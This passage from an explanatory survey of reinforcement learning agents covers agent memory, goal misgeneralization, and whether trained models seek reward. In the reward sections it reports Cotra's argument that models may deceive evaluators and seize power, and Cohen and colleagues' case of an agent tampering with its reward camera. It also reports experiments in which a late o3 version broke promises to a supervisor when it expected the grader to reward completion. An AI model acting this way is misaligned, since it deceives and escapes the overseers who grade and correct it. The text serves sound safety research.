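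Nayebi comes closer to a result about internal states by asking what an agent's memory must keep apart. Take the T-maze with the unreliable sign, and have the agent bet on whether the treasure is in the upper arm. After "Up" the chance is 0.8, and after "Down" it is 0.2. If the memory is in the same state after both signs, the agent bets the same way after both and wins half the time on average. The best agent wins 80% of the time, so the shortfall is $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 37.5\%$. In general, if the right bets differ and each has a chance of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ of winning (here $\gamma$ is a margin, not the discount factor), the average shortfall is at least

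$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma},$$

where $q$ is the share of tested cases in which the memory merges two such histories. An agent with a smaller shortfall must have different memory states after "Up" and "Down".

This conclusion is about what is inside the agent, and it holds under partial observability. But it falls well short of showing that the agent has a world model. The memory has to keep one distinction, and the result doesn't establish whether it also encodes transition probabilities. A researcher can't even tell from simple bets how confident the agent is, since it should bet the same way at 0.8 as at 0.9. To recover the number, the researcher has to offer the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with known odds, and see where it switches. Nayebi stresses that the result is relative to the tests. An agent can forget the sign and still have a perfect record if no bet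 depends on it.

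## Whether the agent represents reward, a goal or neither

An agent's knowledge of its environment doesn't determine what the agent does there. Two robots with the same accurate model of a building could head for different rooms. The claim that an agent trained on reward heads for reward can mean several things.

Take a T-maze in which the treasure lies on a pressure plate. When the agent steps on the plate, a program outside the maze detects it and issues a reward of 4. Four things are easy to confuse here:

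- The reward signal is the number that the program passes to the training algorithm.
- The predicted return is the value head's estimate, about 1.46 at the start of a 50-cell maze.
- A represented goal is information about an outcome, such as reaching the treasure, that steers the agent's behaviour. If a researcher edits this information, the agent goes somewhere else.
- A representation of the reward process is information about what makes the program issue a reward. An agent that acts on it would turn the other way if it learned that the program now reads a different plate.

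An agent can do well without representing a goal or the reward process. It can turn the way the sign pointed using only a learned link between the sign and the turn.

The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input. In the policy-gradient update, the reward multiplies the gradient and so changes the weights. In the T-maze, the reward of 4 arrives after the agent's last action, too late to affect what it does in that episode. Some agents do receive past rewards as observations. The bandit agents of Mikulik and colleagues needed them because the payouts showed which slot machine was better.

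The network represents predicted return, but only some agents, such as MuZero and Q-learning agents, still use it to choose actions after training. Even these agents can correctly predict a reward of 4 for stepping on the plate without any information about the program that produces the reward.

### Two features, one reward

Suppose the network computes two features at the junction. The feature $g$ is +1 if the treasure is in the upper arm and −1 if it is in the lower one. The feature $r$ is +1 if the upper plate will trigger the reward and −1 if the lower one will. The agent turns up with probability

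$$\sigma(w_g\, g + w_r\, r).$$

In training, the treasure always lies on the working plate, so $g = r$ and both weights receive the same gradient. They rise by the same amount, which leaves the difference $w_g - w_r$ at its value before training. If the treasure is then in the upper arm and the working plate is in the lower one, the score becomes $w_g - w_r$, so the agent's turn depends on the initial weights and not on the reward it received.

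Two features are rarely equally strong. If $r$ has half the strength of $g$ and both weights start at zero, $w_r$ grows half as fast, and $r$'s contribution to the score is a quarter as large as $g$'s. The agent then follows the treasure. A feature's strength depends on the observations, the architecture and any earlier training, so the learning rule alone doesn't determine whether an agent will act on a represented goal or on a representation of the reward process.

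### Agents that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately separated such features in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents with PPO on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

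This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

In another game, the agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use.

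These results show that a reward function doesn't determine what an agent will pursue outside training. They are weaker evidence about what the agents represented. The coin agent may have represented the end of the level as a goal, or it may have learned only to keep moving right and jump when blocked. It may even have been following predicted return, since a value head trained on these levels would likely assign a high value to the right-hand end.

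### Moving a goal inside a network

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out which of these it is doing. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network from the goal misgeneralization experiments. The agent, drawn as a mouse, had trained in mazes where the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. It was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was close to the point where the two routes separated.

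In a layer about halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. Setting one number in one of these channels to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching part of the maze, though there was no cheese there. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. In a second experiment, they ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference in activations. The mouse then behaved much as if the cheese were absent.

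This is good evidence of a represented goal by the standards for interventions in the section on agents' memories, because the agent's behaviour changed to match when the researchers changed the represented position. But their control was only partial, since several channels held overlapping information about the cheese and the agent still tended to move towards the corner. The channels also track an object visible in the current image, which is simpler than representing a future outcome.

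Neither the coin agent nor the mouse could have learned much about the reward process, because their only input was a picture of the game, which didn't include the program that issued the reward. They are counterexamples to the claim that reward training always produces agents that pursue reward, but they can't show what an agent would do if it knew how its training worked.

### The case that capable agents will act on reward

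Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, considers such an agent. In the scenario, a company trains one large model on many difficult tasks, with rewards based on human feedback and other measures of performance. Cotra assumes that this makes the model a creative planner with a broad understanding of the world. The argument then runs as follows:

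1. A model that understands the world this well will also understand that it is a model in training, and how people judge its work.
2. People make systematic errors in judgement, so on some tasks deceiving them earns more reward than honest work does.
3. The model is able to work out which tasks these are.
4. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward, so it pushes the model to use that ability.

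Suppose the evaluators misjudge 5% of tasks. A model that always does what they intended scores 95%, while one that predicts their verdicts can score 100%. Cotra calls the second strategy "playing the training game". A model using it appears safe and helpful because this usually gets the most reward, but it deceives people where deception gets more.

Cotra's argument applies whether the model values reward for its own sake or seeks high reward only because that serves some other aim while people are in control. In either case, Cotra argues, the best strategy changes once people lose control, and the model would try to seize power. Cotra concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this kind of training is enough to make models that powerful, and safety efforts stay basic. Cotra assumes the first and last conditions as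 a starting point for discussion and doesn't assert that they are true.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reach a related conclusion by a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has experienced fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera reads.

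A capable agent can test this by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Say the box usually shows 0.6 and the discount factor is 0.98. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card gains 0.4 at every step, a total of

$$\frac{0.4}{1-0.98} = 20.$$

If trying the card reduces reward by 0.1, the test is worthwhile even if the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of only 1%. After a successful test, the agent has a reason to stop people from removing the card. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent could always use more resources to make its reward slightly more secure, which brings it into conflict with people who need those resources.

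They assume, among other things, that the agent can generate hypotheses at least as well as a person, that it plans rationally under uncertainty, that it has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis, and that it would give up little reward by running the test. They also take for granted that the agent chooses actions by planning for whatever it believes its reward to be. An idealised planner does this by construction, and MuZero comes close, since its search adds up predicted rewards. But MuZero's predictions are unreliable for unfamiliar actions, such as holding up the card. A network that computes its actions directly from the latent state may not plan this way.

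### The case that reward only shapes the agent

Turner disputes that last assumption in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and that this does not make the agent seek reward. Turner's example is a robot that earns rewards for putting away trash. Its network might learn a rule that triggers a grabbing movement whenever its trash classifier responds to something near the centre of its view. The rule involves trash and a movement but not reward. Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) repeats the example to illustrate the term "cognitive pattern", which means a computation inside an AI that influences its actions.

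Suppose the room also contains a button that gives the robot an enormous reward. If the robot never presses the button in training, that reward never contributes to a gradient, whatever its size. An action with a one-in-a-million chance per episode has only a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a million episodes.

According to Turner, even a robot capable enough to work out what the button does wouldn't necessarily press it. If the robot's decisions already favour a tidy room, it can foresee that pressing the button would change its weights and make it neglect the trash, which gives it a reason not to press. For a similar reason, people often avoid drugs they know would be rewarding.

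The argument is about agents trained by policy gradients, and Turner makes an exception for agents built to plan for reward. It is therefore compatible with Cohen and colleagues' conclusions about agents that meet their premises, but Turner denies that ordinary training will usually produce such agents.

The conflict with Cotra is more direct, and a small calculation shows where it lies. Suppose a model reasons about how to satisfy its grader (the person or program that scores its output) in a fraction $p$ of episodes. Let $G_1$ be its average return when it does and $G_0$ its average return when it doesn't. The expected return is $J = pG_1 + (1-p)G_0$. If a single weight $x$ sets the fraction through $p = \sigma(x)$, then

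$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} = p(1-p)(G_1 - G_0).$$

The gradient is almost zero for Turner's button because $p$ is almost zero. With Cotra's evaluators, $G_1$ exceeds $G_0$, so the gradient is positive. If $G_1 - G_0 = 0.05$, the gradient is about 0.01 at $p = 0.3$ but only 0.00000005 at $p = 10^{-6}$. Turner and Cotra can therefore both be right about the mechanism while expecting different values of $p$ and $G_1 - G_0$.

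A robot that has never pressed a button resembles the second case. A language model may be closer to the first, because it has read about graders and reinforcement learning before its reward training begins. But if simple habits already earn nearly the full reward, $G_1 - G_0$ is small and reasoning about the grader gains little influence. A model that reasons about the grader on coding tasks that are graded incorrectly also may not do so on other tasks.

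### Why varied training could matter

Training strengthens a strategy that works in every environment more often than a habit that works in only one. Suppose training lasts for 2,000 updates, and each update makes any strategy that works in the current environment 1% stronger. Suppose also that reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than the specific habits.

With a single environment, reward-seeking and the specific habit grow at the same rate, so their ratio doesn't change. With 100 environments, each specific habit gets 20 updates and grows by a factor of 1.2, while reward-seeking gets all 2,000 and grows by a factor of about 440 million. Reward-seeking ends up about 360 times as strong as any specific habit.

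Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) formalises this kind of reasoning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, and van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

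The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the same conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is before training, the more diverse the training has to be for that reasoning to dominate. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability requires multiplying the diversity by about the same factor.

Other strategies besides reward-seeking also work across environments, such as doing what the user intends or using arithmetic. Varied training can explain why a model learns a general strategy in place of specific habits, but not why that strategy would be to satisfy the grader. Whether it is depends on how often the grader rewards something other than what the user intended, and on which strategy the model uses more often to begin with.

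### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested language models for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high rewards without representing its grader. For example, a model might skip difficult software tests out of fixed habit, which cheats the grader without any reasoning about it.

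A reward-seeking model is hard to tell apart from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Stating a conflict in the prompt doesn't distinguish them well either, because models may recognise it as a test. One model in the study said it would side with users because graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy of a model read that the grader rewards one coding style and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. An accompanying article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), defines the grader gap for a style $f$ as

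$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}),$$

where the other authority always disagrees with the grader. Two copies are necessary because documents about a style might make a model use that style more, whoever is said to prefer it. A model that writes in style $f$ 70% of the time in the first copy and 20% in the second has a gap of 50 points. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap.

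They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When two authorities other than the grader disagreed, the average gap changed comparatively little, so later models had not simply become more responsive to the documents or to authority in general.

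Another test measured the model's honesty. The model needed a restricted tool to complete a coding task, but first had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
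|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version well below its original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The late version broke promises at close to its original rate when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, but much less often when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. Its honesty thus depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded.

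Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gap always favoured the authority the copy was trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat its grader, had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. A cheating version of a second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

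These experiments are the best evidence so far that reward training can make a model act on a representation of the reward process. They also give evidence about the size of $p$. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts. One late version was asked for a random odd number, found a note about a grader that rewards even numbers, and answered 4. Reasoning about graders was clearly common enough in these models for training to strengthen it, at least on tasks of this kind.

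In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the effect. Differences in the models or their training could explain this, so the o3 trend isn't yet evidence of what reward training does in general.

A large gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might think grading is the more reliable guide to what the task requires. It might also seek approval as an end in itself, or to avoid having its aims changed by training, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both of these in their definition. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model could want developers to keep it in use, and high reward would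 be only one way to achieve that.

### Observations that would separate the positions

The table below lists tests that distinguish between possible explanations for an agent's behaviour, and the result to expect from each if a single mechanism controls the agent. Real agents may combine mechanisms, as the mouse apparently did.

| Test | Learned reaction | Represented goal | Represented reward process |
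|---|---|---|---|
| The usual object moves, and the agent can see it | Follows the old route | Goes to the object | Goes wherever it believes the reward is |
| Researchers edit the represented position of the object | No such representation to edit | Goes to the edited position | Changes only if its belief about the reward changes |
| The agent learns that the grader now rewards something else | No change | No change | Changes |
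| The agent learns that nobody is grading | No change | No change | May change |

The maze experiments used the first two tests, and the o3 experiments used the third. Nobody has yet combined all three by finding a model's beliefs about its grader in its activations, editing them directly and measuring the grader gap. Anthropic has taken a first step in its report on Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues, in which a monitor that reads activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such awareness is reward-seeking only if it also steers the model's actions.

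Cotra and Turner disagree about how reward-seeking arises, so tests of their views need to vary the training. One could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with an accurate grader and the other with a grader that makes systematic errors. If exploiting errors drives reward-seeking, the grader gap should grow only in the second copy. If it grew equally in both, reasoning about the grader would have to help in some other way, such as by clarifying what counts as a finished task. One could also remove documents about graders and reinforcement learning from the model's earlier training. On Turner's account, this should delay or prevent reward-seeking, because the model would rarely produce the reasoning that reward could strengthen.

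According to Cohen and colleagues, a test is informative if the agent can interfere with its reward in a way it understands but has never practised, such as putting the card in front of the camera. An agent that plans for reward should try this, while an agent that represents a goal, such as a tidy room, should ignore or avoid it. But an agent that plans for reward might still hold back if it expects people to notice and intervene, so refusing to use the card is only weak evidence against such planning unless the agent believes that nobody would stop it.

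## Language-model agents that store text

The agents that Højmark and colleagues tested used a large language model as their policy. Such an agent receives observations as text and writes its reasoning, its actions and often its memories as text. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the tokens available to the model at one moment are its context.

### Activations, cached entries and notes

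Nearly all large language models are Transformers. Each layer computes a vector of activations for each token, and the final layer's vector at the newest token serves as the latent state $z_t$. An output layer turns $z_t$ into a probability for each possible next token. The program that runs the model samples a token from these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. An action such as "lift cup 2" takes several tokens.

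Every layer also computes a key and a value for each token, which attention uses to process later tokens. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so its keys and values never change and the program can store them. These stored keys and values, called the key–value cache, are the agent's memory of the episode. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, the cache uses about 57 kilobytes per token, so a history of 3.5 million tokens would need about 200 gigabytes.

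Once the context is full, the program has to drop tokens and their cached entries, so many agents write a summary first. The program starts a new context that contains the summary, and the model computes new keys and values for it, keeping none of the old activations. A summary or note is a memory that the agent writes by acting, one token at a time. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that this makes mistakes persistent. The agent's records affect its actions, which affect what it records next, so one bad entry can mislead it for many steps.

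A language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text before it is trained with reward, and this pretraining forms most of its latent state. By the time it receives its first reward, it can already represent keys, doors and error messages, and it can write a note and use one. In the earlier illustration with a write weight and a read weight, both would start well above zero, so there would be no long plateau.

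Researchers only partly know how much reinforcement learning then changes the model. In 2025 Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues compared ten language models before and after such training and found that only 5–30% of the weights had changed noticeably. That doesn't measure the change in the latent state, because small changes to a few weights can alter many activations. Some weights may also have stayed the same only because the number formats used in training can't record very small updates. Many training methods deliberately limit the change, either by penalising the model for moving away from its original output probabilities or by freezing its weights and training small added matrices.

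### Rewarding a note for the answer it leads to

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained a model to answer questions about documents far longer than its context. The model has a context of about 8,000 tokens and works as follows:

1. The program cuts the document into chunks of 5,000 tokens.
2. The model reads the question, its current memory and the first chunk. The memory is ordinary text of up to 1,024 tokens and starts out empty.
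3. It writes a new memory, which replaces the old one completely. The program discards the chunk.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every chunk.
5. The model reads only the question and the final memory, and writes its answer.

For training, the model works through the same question $G$ times. Because it draws its tokens at random, the runs produce different notes. A run's reward $R_i$ is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and its advantage is

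$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

Every token in the run gets this same advantage, including those in its intermediate notes. The policy-gradient update uses the advantage in place of $G_t - \hat V$.

This method can teach an agent what to write down, even though a useless sentence in a successful run gets as much credit as the crucial one, because the credit for useless sentences averages out over many runs. Suppose half of the runs record a certain fact, and recording it raises the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 80%. The average reward is 0.45, so in a large group the tokens that record the fact get an average advantage of 0.35. A remark that appears equally often in runs with and without the fact gets an average advantage of zero.

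Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so backpropagation can't carry the training signal from the answer back into the notes. Learning to write a note therefore resembles learning to walk left in the active T-maze, where the agent had to discover over many episodes that the step led to reward. *Memo* (2025) avoids this problem for an agent in a simulated environment by using learned vectors as summaries. The training signal can pass through these vectors, although people can't read them.

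Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on documents of about 60,000 tokens, or 12 chunks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new documents of different lengths. The other models received the whole document in their context.

| Model | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent, 7 billion weights | 81 | 80 | 74 | 72 |
| MemAgent, 14 billion weights | 80 | 81 | 76 | 71 |
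| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 52 | 33 | 2 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights, long-context version | 62 | 52 | 0 | – |
| QwenLong-L1, 32 billion weights | 73 | 31 | 12 | – |

An agent rewrites its stored text 700 times while reading a document of 3.5 million tokens, so it has to keep a fact from the middle through 350 rewrites. If lost facts explained the smaller model's entire decline from 81% to 72%, that model would lose a needed fact only about once every 2,900 rewrites.

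Only part of the model's advantage over its untrained original comes from memory. It was already 29 points ahead at 7,000 tokens, where the document fits into two chunks. The test questions were also generated the same way as those in the first stage of training. On other question-answering tasks, the model's lead was smaller, with a score of 48.2% against the original's 34.7%.

MEM1 updates a compact state after every interaction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as training the model to consolidate the information it has. Memory-R1 keeps separate entries, and a trained manager chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry or leave the store unchanged. Memory-R1 can therefore update one entry without risking the others, whereas MemAgent has to copy everything it keeps at every step.

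### Summaries for agents that have to act

MemAgent has the question when it reads each chunk, which makes relevance easier to judge. But an agent repairing a program can't predict which file path or error message it will need later. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains models for this situation. When fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain, the model is told to summarise the goal, its actions so far, important observations, unresolved errors and plausible next steps. It then continues from the summary and an exact copy of its last two turns. The reward for completing the task trains the summaries and the actions together.

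In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues kept the acting model the same and varied the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. With a sample of 200 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The result therefore suggests, but does not firmly establish, that the choice of summarizing model affects success.

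Every token gets the final reward, so if training treated each stretch between summaries as a separate episode, the reward would seem to arrive at the end of every stretch, and early summaries would get too much credit. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the advantage in each stretch by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote after that stretch. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.9999$ and 20,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.14.

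After training, GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of the software tasks, 6.6 points more than the original model did with untrained summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, it solved 26.2%, a gain of 4.9 points. A smaller model gained 5.5 points on the software tasks and 6.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These gains reflect both better summaries and better actions. The training of GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion weights, also used this method.

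Researchers disagree about how much weight summary tokens should have in training. *FoldAct* (2025) computes a separate loss for them, arguing that summaries that make up 10% of the tokens receive only about 10% of the gradient, although everything afterwards depends on them. Li and colleagues weight all tokens equally, so that runs with many summaries don't count for more than others. FoldAct trains search agents and CompactionRL trains coding agents, so their results don't show which weighting works better.

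A more direct signal comes from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the full history. *RECAP* (2026) rewards summaries that distort later behaviour as little as possible. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) rewards a summariser when a frozen solver continues from the summary as it would from the full history. This training needed a few thousand questions and no answers. On the scale of compression described earlier, such a summary preserves the agent's own policy, so it can also preserve the solver's mistakes.

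Repeated summaries tend to lose rare details, even when the model writes them well. For example, Du says an instruction never to call a certain database directly may survive the first summary but disappear by the third. Du recommends keeping the raw records outside the context as well. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) takes this approach and uses a single reward per episode to train the agent to act, summarise and search its complete history.

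### Notes that keep several possibilities open

A note usually records one conclusion. If an online service times out a few times, an agent might write that the service has failed and then never try it again, so it never finds out that the fault was temporary. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, store several candidate conclusions instead, each with a score $p$ between 0 and 1. When a new observation supports a candidate with strength $\Delta$, the score becomes

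$$p \leftarrow \min\left(1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta),\ 0.99\right).$$

When an observation supports a competing candidate, the score drops to 0.25. The agent later retrieves the candidates together with their scores.

This memory borrows the idea of a belief state but doesn't follow Bayes' rule. For example, the unreliable T-maze sign is right 80% of the time. If every look has strength 0.8 and the agent sees "up, up, down", the memory raises "up" to 0.96 after two looks, then cuts it to 0.25 and gives "down" a score of 0.8. One contradictory look has outweighed two earlier ones, although the correct belief in "up" is still 0.8. The language model also estimates each $\Delta$ itself, and Liao and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

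They tested the memory on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with a Qwen3 model of 80 billion weights. The agent succeeded in 58.7% of tasks with all the memories and 59.9% with half of them, compared with 22.4% without memory and 54.0% with ReadAgent, the best competing method. Most of this lead seems to depend on the agent having the uncertainty, because success fell from 59.9% to 51.8% when it was left out at retrieval. Success fell to 28.7% when the memory stored only single conclusions. Several competing memories that also store single conclusions did better than that, so this version was probably a poor substitute for them.

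In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoided inaccurate beliefs by programming exact ones by hand. Their agents could ask where an object might be and receive a list of places with probabilities. In two of the games, agents did consistently better with these beliefs than with a memory that reported only what they had already observed. Part of the advantage came from prior knowledge included in the beliefs, such as the fact that the game sometimes puts an egg in the rubbish bin. When some hiding places were much likelier than others, the probabilities helped agents finish sooner, but agents given a list without probabilities eventually succeeded about as often.

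*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced PoS, which has a language model write and maintain the belief itself, without further training. The belief lists objects, their states and their relations, with a confidence for each state and relation. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and what it has to do. After every observation, the model proposes an update, and a second component checks it for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed.

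PoS also checks whether the agent is stuck. Over the last few steps, it measures the share of open items that have stayed open ($P$), the share of steps without progress ($S$) and how often the same situation recurs ($R$). For each of the two lists it computes

$$1 - P \max(S, R),$$

and the lower result is the belief's health. If nothing on a list has been resolved and 80% of the steps brought no progress, the health is at most 0.2. When it falls to a set threshold, PoS restricts the next actions, for instance by ruling out the move that keeps the agent going in circles.

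The table gives success rates in per cent for the model Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Benchmark | Whole history in context | Best competing method | PoS | PoS without consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 |
| LOCA-Bench, tasks with long descriptions | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| RCA-100, software failures | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 |
| ClinDiag, medical diagnosis | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 |

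PoS also came first on all four benchmarks with Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, though GLM-5.3 already solved 93.3% of the ALFWorld tasks when given the whole history. On two of the benchmarks, using an unchecked belief worked hardly better than using the whole history or the best competing method. On RCA-100, PoS used about five times as many tokens per case as the agent with the whole history, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

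Several methods that compressed or reorganised the history did worse than leaving it unchanged, and none of them helped GLM-5.3 on ClinDiag. The collapse of the 2025 models in MemAgent's comparison is therefore a poor guide to how much newer models need summaries at moderate lengths.

### Acting against a belief

An accurate belief is of little use if the agent doesn't act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid world where the agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent received the complete map at every step, so it didn't need to remember anything. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions.

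Probes of the activations gave a probability $q(s)$ for each situation the agent could be in. The researchers also inferred a value $g(s)$ for each situation from the agent's own choices. If $T(s,a)$ is the situation that follows action $a$, the belief-action gap of the chosen action is

$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right].$$

Suppose that, under the agent's belief, moving right has a 0.8 probability of leading to a situation worth 3 and a 0.2 probability of leading to one worth 0. Moving right then has an expected value of 2.4. If the agent instead moves up, to a situation worth 1, the gap between the two values is 1.4.

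The average gap fell from 0.467 when the agent had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes found the exact position in fewer unfamiliar situations after the reasoning (13.1%) than before it (34.8%). Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper.

The size of the drop is doubtful, because the inferred values fit the agent poorly. Before reasoning, they predicted 29.2% of its actions in new situations, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The agent's own reports are more convincing. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked the model for an action and facts about its surroundings. In 161 cases its preferred action changed from a good one to a bad one, and in 66 of these all six of its reports about the current situation stayed correct. In three cases where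 the agent walked into a wall, it had correctly reported that the way was blocked.

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in November and trained agents to close it. In one of their tasks, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups before saying where the object is. Before each action, it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The three Qwen models they tested, which accept images and text, sometimes guessed anyway. Depending on the model and the benchmark, they answered on 3–68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own line listed several possibilities.

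A reward for correct answers can't fix this reliably, since a guess between two cups earns the full reward half the time. Sin and colleagues used the simulator to compute the exact belief that the evidence supports. They reward each action $a$ with $\log \pi^*(a \mid b)$, where $\pi^*$ is a teacher that plans ahead from that belief $b$. This reward doesn't depend on the line the agent wrote. With two cups left, lifting one scores 0 and naming one scores −7.42, even if the guess is right.

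After training, the agents answered on only 0.1–2.2% of such turns. The training raised average accuracy across three models and three benchmarks by 17.1 points, whereas two standard methods that rewarded only the outcome lowered it by 1.0 and 5.1 points. One benchmark, HiddenGames, contains new versions of the training games. The other two played no part in the training. Pro-Worlds shows a large picture through a small window, and RoboQuest takes place in simulated kitchens.

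The improvement came from waiting longer to answer. The belief lines did not become consistently more accurate, and each new step brought in about as much evidence as before. This is behavioural evidence that reinforcement learning can change how a model uses its information without much improving that information. But the training was short, with at most 50 updates to small added matrices, so longer training might change more.

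Rewarding the line directly did not help. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion weights.

| What the reward scored | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 24.5 | 18.2 | 34.0 |
| The belief line | 24.6 | 14.6 | 19.7 |
| The action | 35.3 | 23.9 | 55.5 |
| Both | 35.9 | 21.7 | 45.8 |

On HiddenGames, rewarding the line as well as the actions raised the share of lines that exactly matched the evidence from 39% to 57%. But the agent then answered almost every time its line named a single possibility, even when the evidence allowed several.

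Acting on a belief leads to errors when the belief is wrong. Across the three models, the share of episodes in which the agent had enough evidence but still gave a wrong answer rose from 2–4% to 10–15%. The method also requires a simulator that can compute the exact belief, so it can't be used for most real tasks.

### Can a person read the agent's memory?

After a summary replaces the old context, a reader can check what information the agent still has. If a file path is missing from the summary, the recent turns and any outside store, the agent has lost it and must find it again. No one can check an LSTM's cell state this way. The summary's wording might still carry information that a human reader misses, since reward trains the model to write notes for itself.

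The text reveals less about an agent's choices while the earlier context is still available. Okcu and colleagues tracked which move the agent would make if they cut off its reasoning at successive points. In half of the decisions, the preferred move stopped changing by about the midpoint of the reasoning. When the text stated a clear choice, the preference had settled before that statement in 99.87% of cases, typically by 523 tokens. The activations therefore contained enough information to determine the action well before the text stated it.

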